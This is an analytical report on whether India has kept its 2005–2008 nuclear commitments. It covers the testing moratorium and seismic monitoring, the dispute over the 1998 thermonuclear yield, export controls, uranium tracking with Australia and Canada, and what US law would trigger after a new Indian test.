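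India's February 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament did not mention the moratorium, although it covered no first use and a fissile material treaty. The omission is weak evidence of any change, because the statement also covered many other subjects, including space and artificial intelligence. IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal* (2026) reports that India again offered in October 2026 to put its no-first-use pledge into a multilateral legal agreement.

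### How a breach would show

Seismometers would probably provide the first sign of an Indian test. The organization preparing to enforce the test-ban treaty runs a worldwide monitoring system with 308 certified facilities. Its head, Robert Floyd, told the General Assembly in August 2026 that the system's designers had aimed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT and that it now detects 500 tons, just over 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb (United Nations, *General and complete disarmament*, 2026). He conceded that confidence was weakest below that level.

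A seismometer can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake, but not a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one. Radioactive xenon can show that an explosion was nuclear, because fission produces it. The gas reacts with almost nothing and can seep to the surface through cracks in the rock. One common form, xenon-133, loses half its radioactivity in about five days, so detecting it indicates recent fission. However, reactors and medical isotope plants also release radioactive xenon, and a well-sealed test shaft may release very little.

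Satellite photographs could give warning before a test, because engineers have to dig or reopen a shaft, lower the device, lay cables and refill the hole. American satellites saw such preparations at Pokhran in 1995, and Washington pressed India not to go ahead. In 1998 Indian crews did much of the work at night, and the tests surprised American intelligence. Photographs that show no activity are therefore weak evidence that no test is being prepared.

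India's own tests illustrate the limits of seismic monitoring. On 13 May 1998, two days after its main tests, India announced two more explosions, each below a kiloton. Foreign seismologists found no clear sign of them, and American researchers concluded that India had exploded three devices that month, not five as it claimed, according to Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998). Another Physics World report suggested that the signal was weak because India had apparently fired the devices in a sand dune, where loose sand absorbs much of the shock that hard rock would transmit. The nearest station in the monitoring network was also 2,800 kilometers away. Without India's announcement, nobody would have had reason to suspect a test that day from the seismic record.

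India's testing moratorium does not cover subcritical experiments, in which scientists use chemical explosives to compress a small amount of plutonium and see how it behaves. Each fission causes, on average, fewer than one further fission, so any chain reaction dies out and there is no nuclear explosion. India promised in 1998 only to refrain from "test explosions", and in 2025 it described its moratorium as one on "explosive testing". The test-ban treaty also permits subcritical experiments, and the United States conducts them regularly.

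Nobody has the authority to rule on whether India has kept its moratorium. The monitoring organization sends its data to the treaty's signatories, which do not include India, and leaves them to draw conclusions. Because the treaty is not in force, nobody can demand an inspection of Pokhran. But no government or research group is known to have recorded an Indian nuclear explosion since May 1998, which is good evidence, independent of India's word, that there have been none above a few hundred tons. The verdict is *kept*, though a very small explosion might have gone unnoticed.

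### How large was the explosion of 11 May 1998?

According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear weapons, India announced that it had fired three devices together on 11 May 1998: a 43-kiloton thermonuclear bomb, a 12-kiloton fission bomb and a small 0.2-kiloton device. In a thermonuclear bomb, a fission explosion compresses and ignites a second stage containing fusion fuel. If the second stage fails, the bomb still explodes, but with much less force, so the size of the explosion is a clue to whether the design worked.

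Frontline's *Spectral defence* gives the standard relation between the magnitude *m* of the body waves, which travel through the earth's interior, and the yield *Y* in kilotons:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the site. For hard rock in old, stable crust, seismologists commonly use 4.45 and 0.75, which they derived from Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk. The US Geological Survey gave the Indian explosion a magnitude of 5.2. With these constants, that corresponds to a yield of 10 kilotons, less than a fifth of the 55 that India claimed for the three devices together. An explosion of 55 kilotons in such rock should have registered about 5.8.

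The estimated yield depends heavily on the constants. The mantle under the western United States is hot and absorbs more of the shock, so the same bomb produces a weaker signal there. For Nevada, the usual constants are 3.92 and 0.81. In the BARC Newsletter (1998), the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), which designed the Indian devices, compared its test with three American explosions in Colorado and New Mexico. The yields of those explosions are known, so they provide a check on both sets of constants.

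| Explosion | Magnitude | Yield by the hard-rock constants | Yield by the Nevada constants | Announced yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasbuggy, 1967 | 5.1 | 7 kt | 29 kt | 29 kt |
| Rulison, 1969 | 5.3 | 14 kt | 51 kt | 43 kt |
| Rio Blanco, 1973 | 5.4 | 18 kt | 67 kt | 90 kt (three of 30) |
| Pokhran, 11 May 1998 | 5.2 | 10 kt | 38 kt | 55 kt |

BARC was right that a large explosion can produce a modest seismic magnitude. But all three American explosions took place in the region where the mantle absorbs the most seismic energy, which is why the hard-rock constants fail there. Pokhran lies on the old crust of the Indian peninsula, which most seismologists expect to behave more like Semipalatinsk. Even if it behaved like Nevada, the estimated yield would still be well below India's figure.

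BARC also argued that the waves from the two larger devices, which it fired simultaneously in shafts about a kilometer apart, could have partly canceled each other in some directions and lowered the average magnitude. If this effect lowered the average by 0.2, the true magnitude was 5.4. The hard-rock constants then give a yield of 18 kilotons, a third of the claim, while the Nevada constants give 67. The official figure therefore requires both the interference and a mantle like Nevada's.

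Published foreign estimates are close to the hard-rock estimate. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at the University of Arizona, put the total at 10 to 15 kilotons, according to Tucson Weekly's *Nuke Duds?*. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, warns that the formulas in use differ by more than a factor of four, and that its author couldn't judge whether Wallace's suited the geology of Pokhran. The seismic evidence makes India's claim unlikely, but it doesn't show the thermonuclear device's yield separately, because the waves from all three explosions arrived together.

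### Santhanam's charge and the government's reply

The most damaging criticism came from K. Santhanam, who had led the 1998 test project for the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the agency that installed instruments around the shafts. In August 2009 he said publicly that the thermonuclear test had fallen short. The next month, he and the former government adviser Ashok Parthasarathi claimed in *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (Santhanam 2009) that the fusion stage had failed.

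Part of his evidence was the condition of the test site. DRDO measured the fission bomb's yield at 25 kilotons and its crater at 25 meters across. He argued that a thermonuclear explosion of 50 kilotons should have left a crater almost 70 meters across. The thermonuclear test left only a slight depression, and the shaft and the winch frame over it survived. He also described a meeting in late 1998 at which DRDO and BARC disagreed about the yield. Brajesh Mishra, the national security adviser, took a voice vote that included the military chiefs, then announced that the government would stand by BARC.

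Kakodkar, still head of the Atomic Energy Commission, and R. Chidambaram, its head in 1998, replied a week after the article, The Hindu reported. They put the yields at 15 kilotons for the fission bomb and 45 for the thermonuclear one. Chidambaram said that specialists from both organizations had rejected DRDO's data after finding anomalies in it. He attributed the missing crater to the difference in rock between the two shafts, one in rhyolite and the other in granite. He also said that rock samples from the thermonuclear shaft contained significant quantities of radioactive manganese and sodium produced by fusion neutrons.

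Neither side's evidence is as strong as it claimed. The numbers in Santhanam's crater argument are weak. A crater's width grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so doubling the yield at a similarly scaled depth would widen a 25-meter crater to about 31 meters, not 70. Chidambaram said he couldn't understand which scaling law Santhanam had used. The manganese and sodium don't settle the matter for BARC either, because designers often boost the first stage with a little fusion fuel, which produces the same neutrons. The samples could therefore show that some fusion took place without showing that the second stage worked.

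Santhanam's figures also conflict with Wallace's, since 25 kilotons for the fission bomb alone exceeds Wallace's total for all three devices. But they fit the Nevada constants, which give a total of 38 kilotons. That would leave about 13 for the thermonuclear bomb, roughly what a first stage might produce on its own. With either set of constants, the second stage probably yielded much less than BARC claimed. A firmer answer would require the bomb's design and the full sample data, both of which are secret.

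Both sides also had motives beyond the physics. According to *'Fizzle' claim for thermonuclear test refuted* (Varadarajan, 2009), Santhanam said on television in June 2007 that India "should not have any problem legalising" its position on testing, provided it could test again if international security changed. By 2009 he was warning against a "stampede" to sign the test-ban treaty and calling for more tests, the Foreign Policy Association reported. The government could not admit a failure without weakening its deterrent and alarming the countries that had just opened nuclear trade with it.

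The dispute supplies the main technical argument for testing again. Santhanam wrote that BARC had still not turned the thermonuclear device into a usable weapon after 11 years. He thought it "farcical" to put a 25-kiloton warhead on a missile with a range of 3,500 kilometers and wanted warheads of 150 to 350 kilotons. Kakodkar replied that the 1998 tests had given India the ability to build weapons of up to 200 kilotons, and that it needed no more tests. India could also deter an attack without thermonuclear bombs, since a 25-kiloton warhead is more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

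### Pressure to resume testing, 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States had not conducted a nuclear explosion since 1992. Sakshi Post's *Trump announces US will start testing nukes in break from 33 years* noted that Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, so Trump might have meant delivery systems. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) noted that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests the weapons themselves, and that later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary had not cleared up the confusion.

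Nearly five months later, on 24 March 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that the administration had not decided "how or what any testing program would look like", but he did not rule out underground explosions (The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*). He accused Russia and China of secret tests and put the Chinese ones in "the hundreds of tons", which the monitoring system may miss. Both countries deny this. At the end of August, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was still warning that any resumption could prompt other countries to test in response, according to ETV Bharat's *UN Spotlights Nuclear Weapon States' Refusal To Ratify Test Ban Treaty* (2026).

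In a television interview soon after his order, Trump also claimed that Pakistan was testing. According to The Wire, India's foreign ministry said on 7 November that it had "taken note" of the remark, and it accused Pakistan of a long history of secret nuclear activities. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that India was distorting Trump's words and that Pakistan had last tested in May 1998. India reaffirmed its moratorium at the United Nations that month, though it could have used Trump's claim as grounds for reconsidering the policy.

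Some Indian commentators wanted to reconsider the moratorium. According to South Asian Voices (2025), an online magazine on the region's security, they cited China's growing arsenal and old doubts about India's thermonuclear bomb. The magazine's contributor thought calls for new tests lacked "scholarly responsibility". A commentator in ThePrint also argued that India had little freedom to test, because a test would have consequences under its agreement with the United States.

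### Why the moratorium has held

India has not conducted a nuclear test since May 1998. It may have refrained to protect its nuclear trade, to avoid other diplomatic consequences, or because its scientists needed no more tests. The lack of tests is equally consistent with all three explanations, so by itself it is not evidence for one over the others.

India began the moratorium ten years before suppliers opened nuclear trade to it, so fear of losing that trade can't explain why it didn't test in the early years. But it was under American sanctions until 2001 and wanted them lifted. India has had more to lose from a test since 2008, because it now runs its safeguarded reactors on imported uranium and American law would again impose penalties.

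The diplomatic explanation covers the whole period better. An Indian test would give Pakistan, and perhaps China, a reason to test. It would also damage India's effort to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States has backed since 2010, and probably put membership out of reach. The moratorium has not been enough to get India admitted. Williams (2016), in *A Path Forward on Indian NSG Membership*, counted it among the commitments India had kept but judged India's record still insufficient for membership.

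The claim that India had no need to test comes mainly from the officials responsible for the 1998 devices, who would have been embarrassed to say otherwise. The dispute with Santhanam shows that at least some weapons specialists disagreed. Even a government that believed these specialists might refrain from testing if it thought fission bombs were enough.

In his statement, Vajpayee pointed out that India had exercised restraint for 24 years after its 1974 explosion. During those years India had not promised to refrain from testing and had no nuclear deal to protect. The present pause is only about four years longer, so its length is poor evidence that the terms of 2005 caused it.

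A nuclear test explosion by the United States would help show why India has not tested, because it would make an Indian test easier to defend abroad without removing the penalties in American law. If India then tested, the diplomatic consequences had probably been holding it back. If it still refrained, the risk of losing trade or the lack of a need to test would look more important, and only information from inside the weapons program could show which.

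## India's other undertakings and who keeps the record

In 2005 India also promised to control its nuclear and missile exports, to keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from spreading to new states, and to work for a treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons. These promises drew less attention than the ones on inspections and testing, partly because India's embassy described them as existing policy. No international body checks them, but the US Congress requires the American president to do so and report every year.

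### Export controls

India promised comprehensive export control laws and adherence to the guidelines of the NSG and the MTCR, the suppliers' groups for nuclear and missile goods. It sent letters of adherence in September 2008, and the MTCR admitted it in June 2016. The MTCR decides by consensus, so no member thought India's controls bad enough to keep it out. India later joined two similar groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods. The joint statement had not asked it to join either, though the Hyde Act made it an American goal that India follow their rules.

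Enforcement is harder to judge. If controlled goods were shipped to a buyer who should not have them, outsiders would usually learn of it only from an intelligence agency, a customs seizure or an inspection in the buyer's country. In 2015 Carlson considered it unclear how effective India's controls were. India *kept* its promise to adopt the rules, but how well it enforces them is *not testable on open evidence*.

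The U.S. Code requires the United States to end nuclear exports to India after any "materially significant transfer" by an Indian person that violates either group's guidelines. The president can continue the exports if he determines that ending them would seriously harm nonproliferation or endanger American security. He can also continue them if the seller acted privately, the Indian government did not know and India is taking action against the seller. No president is known to have ended exports under this clause. For years a cutoff would have had little effect on India, since American companies had not begun nuclear trade with India by June 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service.

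### Enrichment and reprocessing

India promised not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that do not already have it. Such transfers can stay hidden for a long time, as when the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology abroad for more than ten years before Western governments exposed it. But no government is known to have accused India of a similar sale since 2005, and Carlson, otherwise a severe critic of India's record, mentions none. The verdict is *kept*, though the promise only required India to continue what it was already doing.

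Carlson objects that India's promises on technology and exports cover only part of what the NPT requires of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The treaty bars those five from helping any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. He reads this as including a duty to prevent unauthorized transfers, so a government could breach it through carelessness.

### A treaty to end production

India promised to work with the United States for a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. No such treaty exists. Pakistan has blocked negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament since 2009, while India still says it supports them. In 2016 the Australian foreign ministry said that India was working with Australia and others to promote negotiations, according to the Australian Senate's Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Legislation Committee.

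The verdict is again *kept*. India went on making plutonium for weapons, but the Bush administration had told Congress that it would not insist on a halt. The promise has required nothing of India so far, and as long as Pakistan blocks the talks, nobody can find out whether India would sign. In 2015, Carlson counted India, Pakistan and North Korea as the only countries still producing fissile material for weapons. As a stronger test, he suggested that India could offer Pakistan a bilateral agreement to stop.

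### Iran

India made no promise about Iran in the joint statement. Congress made it an American goal to secure India's "full and active participation" in efforts to isolate and contain Iran over its weapons programs. The Hyde Act also requires the president to assess India's participation every year and, if it falls short, to describe what the United States has done about it.

*Bush report says India complying with Hyde Act on Iran* (Varadarajan 2008) describes a favorable assessment that the Bush administration sent to Congress in September 2008. The administration's report listed India's votes against Iran at the IAEA and its compliance with Security Council resolutions among the steps India had taken "to support the U.S." The Indian government had always maintained that it voted on its own assessment of Iran, and the votes are consistent with either explanation.

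India's recent conduct is hard to describe as full participation. The Wire reported that in July 2026, while the United States was carrying out new strikes on Iran, India and Australia issued a joint statement urging "all parties" to show restraint. Australia is an American ally, so the position was hardly hostile. India never accepted the condition, so none of the five verdicts applies.

### The report Congress asked for

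The Hyde Act required the president to submit a first compliance report within 180 days after the 123 Agreement took effect (by 4 June 2009) and another every year after that. By October 2026 eighteen reports had fallen due. In each, the president must either state that India is in full compliance with its commitments or identify every problem. If there are problems, the president must also explain what the United States did about them, how India responded and whether nuclear trade with India is still in America's security interest. This is stricter than the Glenn amendment, under which a president can choose not to make a finding.

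The reports must also include estimates of how much uranium India mined in the past year, how much of it probably went into weapons, and how fast India is producing fissile material and warheads. They must include an analysis of whether imported uranium has affected the rate at which India makes weapons. The president must submit them in unclassified form but can add a classified annex, so even a published report might leave out the most useful numbers.

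None of these yearly reports seems to be publicly available. Presidents may still have sent them, because the act requires delivery to committees of Congress but not publication. President Obama delegated the duty to the secretary of state in April 2010, so his administration evidently knew about it. Without the reports, people outside Congress have no general American finding on whether India has complied since the deal took effect.

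The broadest known American assessments date from September 2008, before trade began. Besides the report on Bush's determinations, his administration sent Congress a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement. According to Varadarajan, it argued that India had "no apparent incentive" to divert anything from its civil plants, because its other plants already had every capability the civil ones were likely to have. But a state that already makes plutonium for weapons may still want more than its military plants can produce.

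The known later assessments are narrower. Obama's February 2010 certification covered only the safeguards agreement and India's declaration of its facilities. That May, Energy Secretary Steven Chu sent Congress another proliferation assessment and other documents on a new arrangement for reprocessing American-supplied fuel in India. According to the Congressional Research Service, these documents concluded that the arrangement would not increase the risk of proliferation.

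Public reports could have settled two disputes. India missed its date for placing the Rajasthan spent-fuel pool under safeguards by more than a decade. In 2008 Congress had amended the act to require the president to report any material inconsistency between the Separation Plan's schedule and India's notices to the IAEA. A report would show whether the State Department noticed the delay and considered it material. The reports must also include an assessment of India's compliance with the joint statement, so they should show whether American officials agree with Carlson that India went back on its promise of an Additional Protocol for its civil plants.

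Outsiders have to piece together what the yearly report should tell them from other sources.

| What the yearly report must cover | Best public substitute |
|---|---|
| Facilities that India has newly placed under safeguards | The IAEA's list of facilities |
| Uranium mined in India, and the share used for weapons | Rough calculations from what each reactor needs |
| Rate of production of fissile material and warheads | Estimates by the International Panel on Fissile Materials and SIPRI |
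| Effect of imported uranium on weapons production | Independent calculations; no official finding |
| India's compliance as a whole | The opinions of other governments and of specialists, who disagree |

Congress has since asked for a different kind of report. A defense law that President Trump signed in December 2025 requires the secretary of state to set up regular consultations with India on the 2008 agreement. According to IANS's *Trump signs NDAA seeking expanded military engagement with India*, the State Department must report within 180 days and then yearly for five years. IANS lists the subjects as how the agreement is working, India's rules on liability for nuclear accidents, and joint diplomacy on nuclear trade. The last two have more to do with removing obstacles to trade than with checking India's promises.

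A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would go further and end all recurring State Department reports that date from before 30 September 2025. It is unclear whether this would include the Hyde Act report, since the act assigns that report to the president.

### What tracking by origin adds

The suppliers' 2008 waiver left each government to set its own terms for selling to India. Several, including Australia and Canada, normally require both IAEA inspection and the right to track their own uranium through the buyer's plants.

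Suppose an Indian reactor under safeguards uses 32 tonnes of uranium in a year, eight from Australia and 24 from Kazakhstan, and produces 120 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA has to account for all 120 kilograms, but it does not record which country supplied the uranium. Australia wants to track its quarter, or 30 kilograms, because its agreement with India attaches conditions to that plutonium. No instrument could identify the Australian share once the fuel is mixed, so the two governments assign each supplier a share of the plutonium and follow it on paper.

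Without such accounts, a supplier cannot tell whether the buyer is meeting its conditions. For example, India needs Australia's written consent before it sends Australian material to a third country, and Australia also has rights over enrichment and reprocessing, according to *Australia–India uranium deal* (MacGregor, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026). No one can tell when these rights apply without knowing which plutonium counts as Australian. Detailed accounts might also reveal when India has exempted or substituted a supplier's material, which the IAEA may not disclose on its own. Agreed accounts of heavy water would likewise have helped the United States after the 1974 explosion by assigning each country a share of the Cirus plutonium in advance.

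Tracking also has limits, because it relies on the buyer's reports and covers neither plants outside safeguards nor the domestic uranium that India can put to other uses because it imports uranium. India long refused tracking, arguing that IAEA safeguards were enough. That is a fair answer if a supplier worries only about diversion from inspected plants, since the agency looks for missing material whatever its origin, but it does not help a supplier enforce its own conditions. Carlson found the refusal hard to understand, because India could easily produce the figures once it had modern accounting. India may have disliked giving each supplier a separate claim over part of its plutonium.

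### Australia's conditions

Australia had long refused to sell uranium to countries outside the NPT, but it dropped the ban for India and signed a nuclear agreement in September 2014. A year later, its parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties published *Report 151* (2015). According to Tilemann, a former Australian diplomat, the committee advised the government to bring the agreement into force but to approve no sales until certain conditions were met. Tilemann thought most of the conditions unexpected. HuffPost reported that they included full separation of India's military and civil facilities, an independent nuclear regulator, an IAEA check that Indian inspections followed best practice, and better planning for radioactive waste and old reactors. The committee also wanted Australia to encourage India to join the test-ban treaty, according to World Nuclear News' *Cautious approval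 for Australia-India uranium trade*.

On 11 November 2015 the government replied that these conditions were important but India had already taken steps on each one. It refused to defer exports, and the agreement entered into force that month.

The Treaty of Rarotonga, which created a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific, also posed a legal difficulty, because it allows Australia to sell uranium only to countries with the safeguards the NPT requires. Critics thought this ruled India out, because India accepts inspection only at certain plants (Davenport 2026, *Australia Clears Path to Export Uranium to India*). Parliament responded in 2016 with a law specifically for India. It treats exports as consistent with Australia's treaty obligations if both the Australian agreement and India's IAEA agreement are in force and the responsible official is satisfied that IAEA safeguards will apply. The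 law protects mining companies from lawsuits in Australia, but it cannot change what the treaty requires.

During the debate on that law, the foreign ministry told senators that the measures to stop diversion of Australian uranium in India were at least as strong as those for other customers. Yet the two governments had not fully agreed how India would report on the material. SBS's *Uranium exports set for India, UAE* reported that Julie Bishop, then the foreign minister, had said exports could start as soon as the governments signed an administrative arrangement. They concluded one, but India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in July 2026 that disagreements over reporting had prevented them from putting it into operation. After almost two more years of talks, Australia and India signed a working arrangement on 9 July 2026.

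It is hard to say which side gave way, because the arrangement is confidential (Budhwar, 2026, *Securing N-Fuel Amid the India-Australia Annual Summit*). The Australian government says that it sets up procedures for tracking and accounting, but Davenport reports that neither government has explained how they will work. An official Indian statement presented the sale as a sign of confidence in India's record, according to IANS's *Pact with Australia paves way for India’s nuclear power projects* (2026). India probably conceded something, since it had once refused tracking altogether and Australia held out for reporting that satisfied it.

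Australian authorities now consider the treaties committee's conditions met, according to Nuclear News' *Terms finalized for Australian uranium exports to India* (2026). That is doubtful for the separation of India's civil and military plants, because an accounting agreement cannot separate them and eight Indian power reactors that feed the public grid are still outside safeguards. India gave its nuclear regulator a statutory basis in December 2025, but that alone does not make the regulator independent.

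### Canada's sales

Canada resumed nuclear trade with India much sooner, despite its experience with Cirus. It signed an agreement in 2010. By Budhwar's figures, the Canadian company Cameco has supplied about 5,460 tonnes of uranium since 2008, second only to Kazakhstan's state company among foreign suppliers.

Canada's written terms on reprocessing are looser than Australia's, according to *Mapping Australia in India's Broader Uranium Strategy*, published by the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA. Canada requires only that India reprocess the material in plants under IAEA safeguards. Australia adopted the American agreement's stricter terms, which require a plant dedicated to safeguarded material and a further agreement on procedures.

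It is less clear how Canada tracks its uranium. Carlson lists Canada among the countries that normally require tracking, and wrote in 2015, when the Canadian agreement was already in force, that India had refused to allow it. This suggests that Canada accepted less than its usual terms, but Carlson does not describe the Canadian arrangement, which may include some other form of reporting.

On 2 March 2026 Cameco agreed to supply India with nearly 22 million pounds of uranium oxide between 2027 and 2035, for about 2.6 billion Canadian dollars. That amount contains roughly 8,500 tonnes of uranium, or about 940 tonnes a year. India now imports about 800 tonnes a year for its safeguarded heavy-water reactors, according to MP-IDSA. Cameco alone could therefore more than meet those reactors' present demand, although India's needs will grow as it builds more.

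Sales by other countries weakened Australia's bargaining position. *Why India's $2.6 bn uranium pact with Canada matters for clean energy* (Singh, 2026) reports that India imported no uranium in the financial years 2022 and 2023. India could evidently run its reactors on fuel it already had, and it could buy more from Kazakhstan, Canada or Russia whenever it wanted. Australia could withhold its uranium until it was satisfied with the reporting, but it could not make other suppliers ask for the same.

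## The termination clause and what a test would set in motion

Australia could refuse to sell uranium until India agreed to report on it, but it could not stop India from buying elsewhere. The United States would face the same problem if India tested another nuclear weapon. Under the Hyde Act, a test can end American nuclear trade with India. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no similar rule for its other members, and several of them sell India far more than American companies do.

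### The president's finding

Under Section 106 of the Hyde Act, as recorded in the U.S. Code, the waivers that opened nuclear trade lapse "if the President determines" that India has detonated a nuclear explosive device after 18 December 2006, the day Bush signed the act. Even if India tests, the waivers therefore remain in force until the president makes that finding, and the section sets no deadline or standard of evidence for it.

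Even senators who knew the law well tended to leave this step out. Christopher Dodd told his colleagues at a hearing he chaired on 18 September 2008 that under the Hyde Act "any Indian nuclear test would end the waivers" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Agreement for Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation with India*, 2009).

If India announced a test, as it did in 1998, a president could hardly avoid the finding, but a small secret test would leave him more choice. The Glenn amendment, the older law that penalizes nuclear explosions, covers any device designed to release more nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. The international monitoring network detects explosions down to about 500 tons, roughly a million times the amendment's threshold. A president might learn of a smaller test from spies or intercepted messages and decide to say nothing. The Carter administration never made a finding about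 the 1979 flash, though it had much more evidence than that.

The Hyde Act's separate cut-off for improper nuclear or missile exports from India is triggered differently. It requires no presidential finding, although somebody still has to judge whether a transfer was "materially significant". The president can keep American exports going on nonproliferation or security grounds, or because the seller acted privately. Congress does not have to review either decision before it takes effect, as it must when the president decides to continue exports after a test.

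### An Indian test, step by step

The table shows what would happen under the American statutes, the 123 Agreement and the suppliers' waiver if India announced an underground test of 20 kilotons.

| Step | What the text provides | Who has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding (Hyde Act, section 106) | The Hyde Act waivers lapse | The president decides whether and when to make it |
| Export ban (Atomic Energy Act, section 129) | No American nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state that the president finds has tested | The president can lift the ban; Congress has 60 days of session to overrule him |
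| Notice (123 Agreement, Article 14) | Either side may end the agreement on a year's written notice, with reasons | The president decides whether to give notice, and can withdraw it |
| Consultation (Article 14) | The governments must consult promptly; the side ending the agreement may then stop cooperation | The president decides whether the talks have failed |
| Right of return (Article 14) | The United States may take back what it supplied and any plutonium made with it | The president decides whether to ask; India must agree on quantities and compensation |
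| Fuel assurances (Article 5(6)) | If fuel supplies fail, the two governments convene friendly suppliers to restore them | The State Department decides whether it thinks the promise applies |
| Suppliers' waiver | Any member may call for consultations | Each government decides on its own trade; a joint cut-off needs consensus |
| Safeguards | They continue on the plants India has listed and on everything the United States supplied | India claims a right to undefined "corrective measures"; the IAEA must agree before a listed plant leaves safeguards |

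Lifting the export ban would not be enough to restore trade. The Hyde Act waivers also cover India's refusal of full-scope safeguards, its 1998 tests and its continuing weapons work, and each of these would block exports again once the waivers lapsed. The president could override them in a similar way, but for the missing safeguards he would have to send a license to Congress for review every year. He could not renew the Hyde Act's exemption for the agreement itself, because that power expired on 8 October 2008. Restoring trade on its previous terms would probably take a new law.

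Congress also has less power to overrule the president than the table suggests. As the U.S. Code records, Congress could originally reject his decision to lift the ban by a concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. In 2008 it replaced this with a joint resolution, which he can. A president who wanted to continue exports would then lose only if two-thirds of both houses voted against him. (The Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use the older kind of resolution to overturn executive decisions, so the change gave up little in practice.)

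The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses exports of reactors and fuel, relies on the president to determine whether a country has tested. Its rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Conduct resulting in termination of nuclear exports*, bars licenses for a non-nuclear-weapon state once the president finds that it has exploded a nuclear device.

The two governments have disagreed about how quickly the 123 Agreement lets the United States end cooperation. According to Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball's *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions* (2008), Indian officials treated the year's notice as a cooling-off period. But the State Department told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the United States could give notice and stop cooperating "at once". Article 14, published in the U.S. State Department's *U.S and India Release Text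 of 123 Agreement* (2007), falls between these positions. It requires consultations first, but lets the side that wants to leave decide for itself whether they have failed.

The dispute makes little practical difference for new exports. The State Department described the text as a framework that "does not compel any specific cooperation". Congress stated in its 2008 approval act that the agreement does not override the Hyde Act or the Atomic Energy Act, according to the U.S. Code's *United States and India Nuclear Cooperation*. The United States could therefore refuse every export license from the day of the finding, without waiting for the agreement to end.

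Article 14 also gives India an argument for leniency. The two governments must take into account whether a test was a response to a "changed security environment" or to similar actions by other states. If China or Pakistan had tested first, India would surely cite this passage. The United States would have to consider the argument but could still stop cooperating.

The right of return would be weaker in practice than it is on paper. The Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to obtain this right in case the buyer tests, and when Dodd asked whether the agreement met that requirement, the State Department said it did. But before removing anything, the United States would have to consult India, give special consideration to keeping India's reactors running, and pay fair market value plus the costs of removal. The governments would also have to agree on the amounts and on safe transport,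 so India could delay a return by disputing the price. Spent fuel would be even harder to recover because it is intensely radioactive and the Hyde Act makes it American policy not to bring Indian spent fuel to the United States without a congressional review.

The United States could take back little at present. The right to reclaim items covers only those transferred under the 2008 agreement, and the American-built reactors at Tarapur were supplied under an earlier one.

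The fuel assurances would probably help India little, since the State Department has told Congress that they do not cover a cut-off after a test. India could reply that the termination article says its purpose is not "to derogate from" India's rights under Article 5(6). That argument would not get it much fuel, since the promise is to convene other suppliers, who could refuse.

Those suppliers would hold the consultations that the Nuclear Suppliers Group waiver provides for, then decide by consensus whether to end cooperation (Pacific Forum, 2019), so Russia or France could block a joint cut-off. Governments could still stop selling on their own, because the waiver is "without prejudice to national positions" (Rediff, *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document*, 2008).

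When Japan signed its own nuclear agreement with India in 2016, it recorded in a separate note that it regards India's 2008 statement on testing as the basis of cooperation and could end the agreement if that changed. Japanese steelmakers supply heavy reactor parts that few other companies can make, so if Japan stopped supplying them, it could delay reactors that India bought from France or the United States.

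Inspections would continue if the 123 Agreement ended. Its articles on peaceful use, safeguards, storage and reprocessing stay in force for as long as any supplied item remains in India. The paragraph in which India links permanent safeguards to corrective measures also stays in force, so the old argument about fuel and inspections would continue too. The reactors India built itself would stay under its separate agreement with the IAEA.

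### The older sanctions

The Glenn amendment would probably hurt India more than the loss of American nuclear trade under the Hyde Act, which would cut off almost nothing that India now buys. The amendment would end arms sales, military export licenses, U.S. government credit, and American bank loans to the Indian government. India has bought roughly $20 billion of American arms since 2008, and American engines power its Tejas fighter.

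The Glenn amendment is also harder for a president to soften than the ban on nuclear exports. He can lift the export ban unless Congress stops him, but he can delay the Glenn sanctions only briefly and can waive them only after Congress votes to let him. If Congress did nothing, nuclear exports could resume but arms sales could not.

A 1999 law could also bring back sanctions if India tested again. It let the president waive the sanctions that followed India's 1998 tests, but according to the U.S. Code, those waivers cease to apply if India "detonates a nuclear explosive device" after 25 October 1999. The clause does not mention a presidential finding, so on a plain reading, a new test would revive the 1998 sanctions even if the president said nothing. This has not been tried in practice. Officials would still have to decide that an explosion had taken place, and it is unclear who could make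 them enforce the sanctions if the president disagreed.

### Tarapur

India has already lost one American fuel supply. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply two reactors at Tarapur with enriched uranium for 30 years, and India agreed to use no other fuel there. Shipments continued after India's 1974 explosion, though with growing delays.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 caused the real break by making full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports, with a grace period that ended in March 1980. India refused, arguing that Congress could not change an existing agreement with a later law and that Tarapur itself was already under safeguards.

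In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously against granting two fuel licenses. President Carter overruled it the next month, arguing that refusing the fuel would seriously harm nonproliferation. In September the House voted 298 to 98 to stop him, but the Senate supported him 48 to 46. His decision stood because the procedure then in force required both houses to object.

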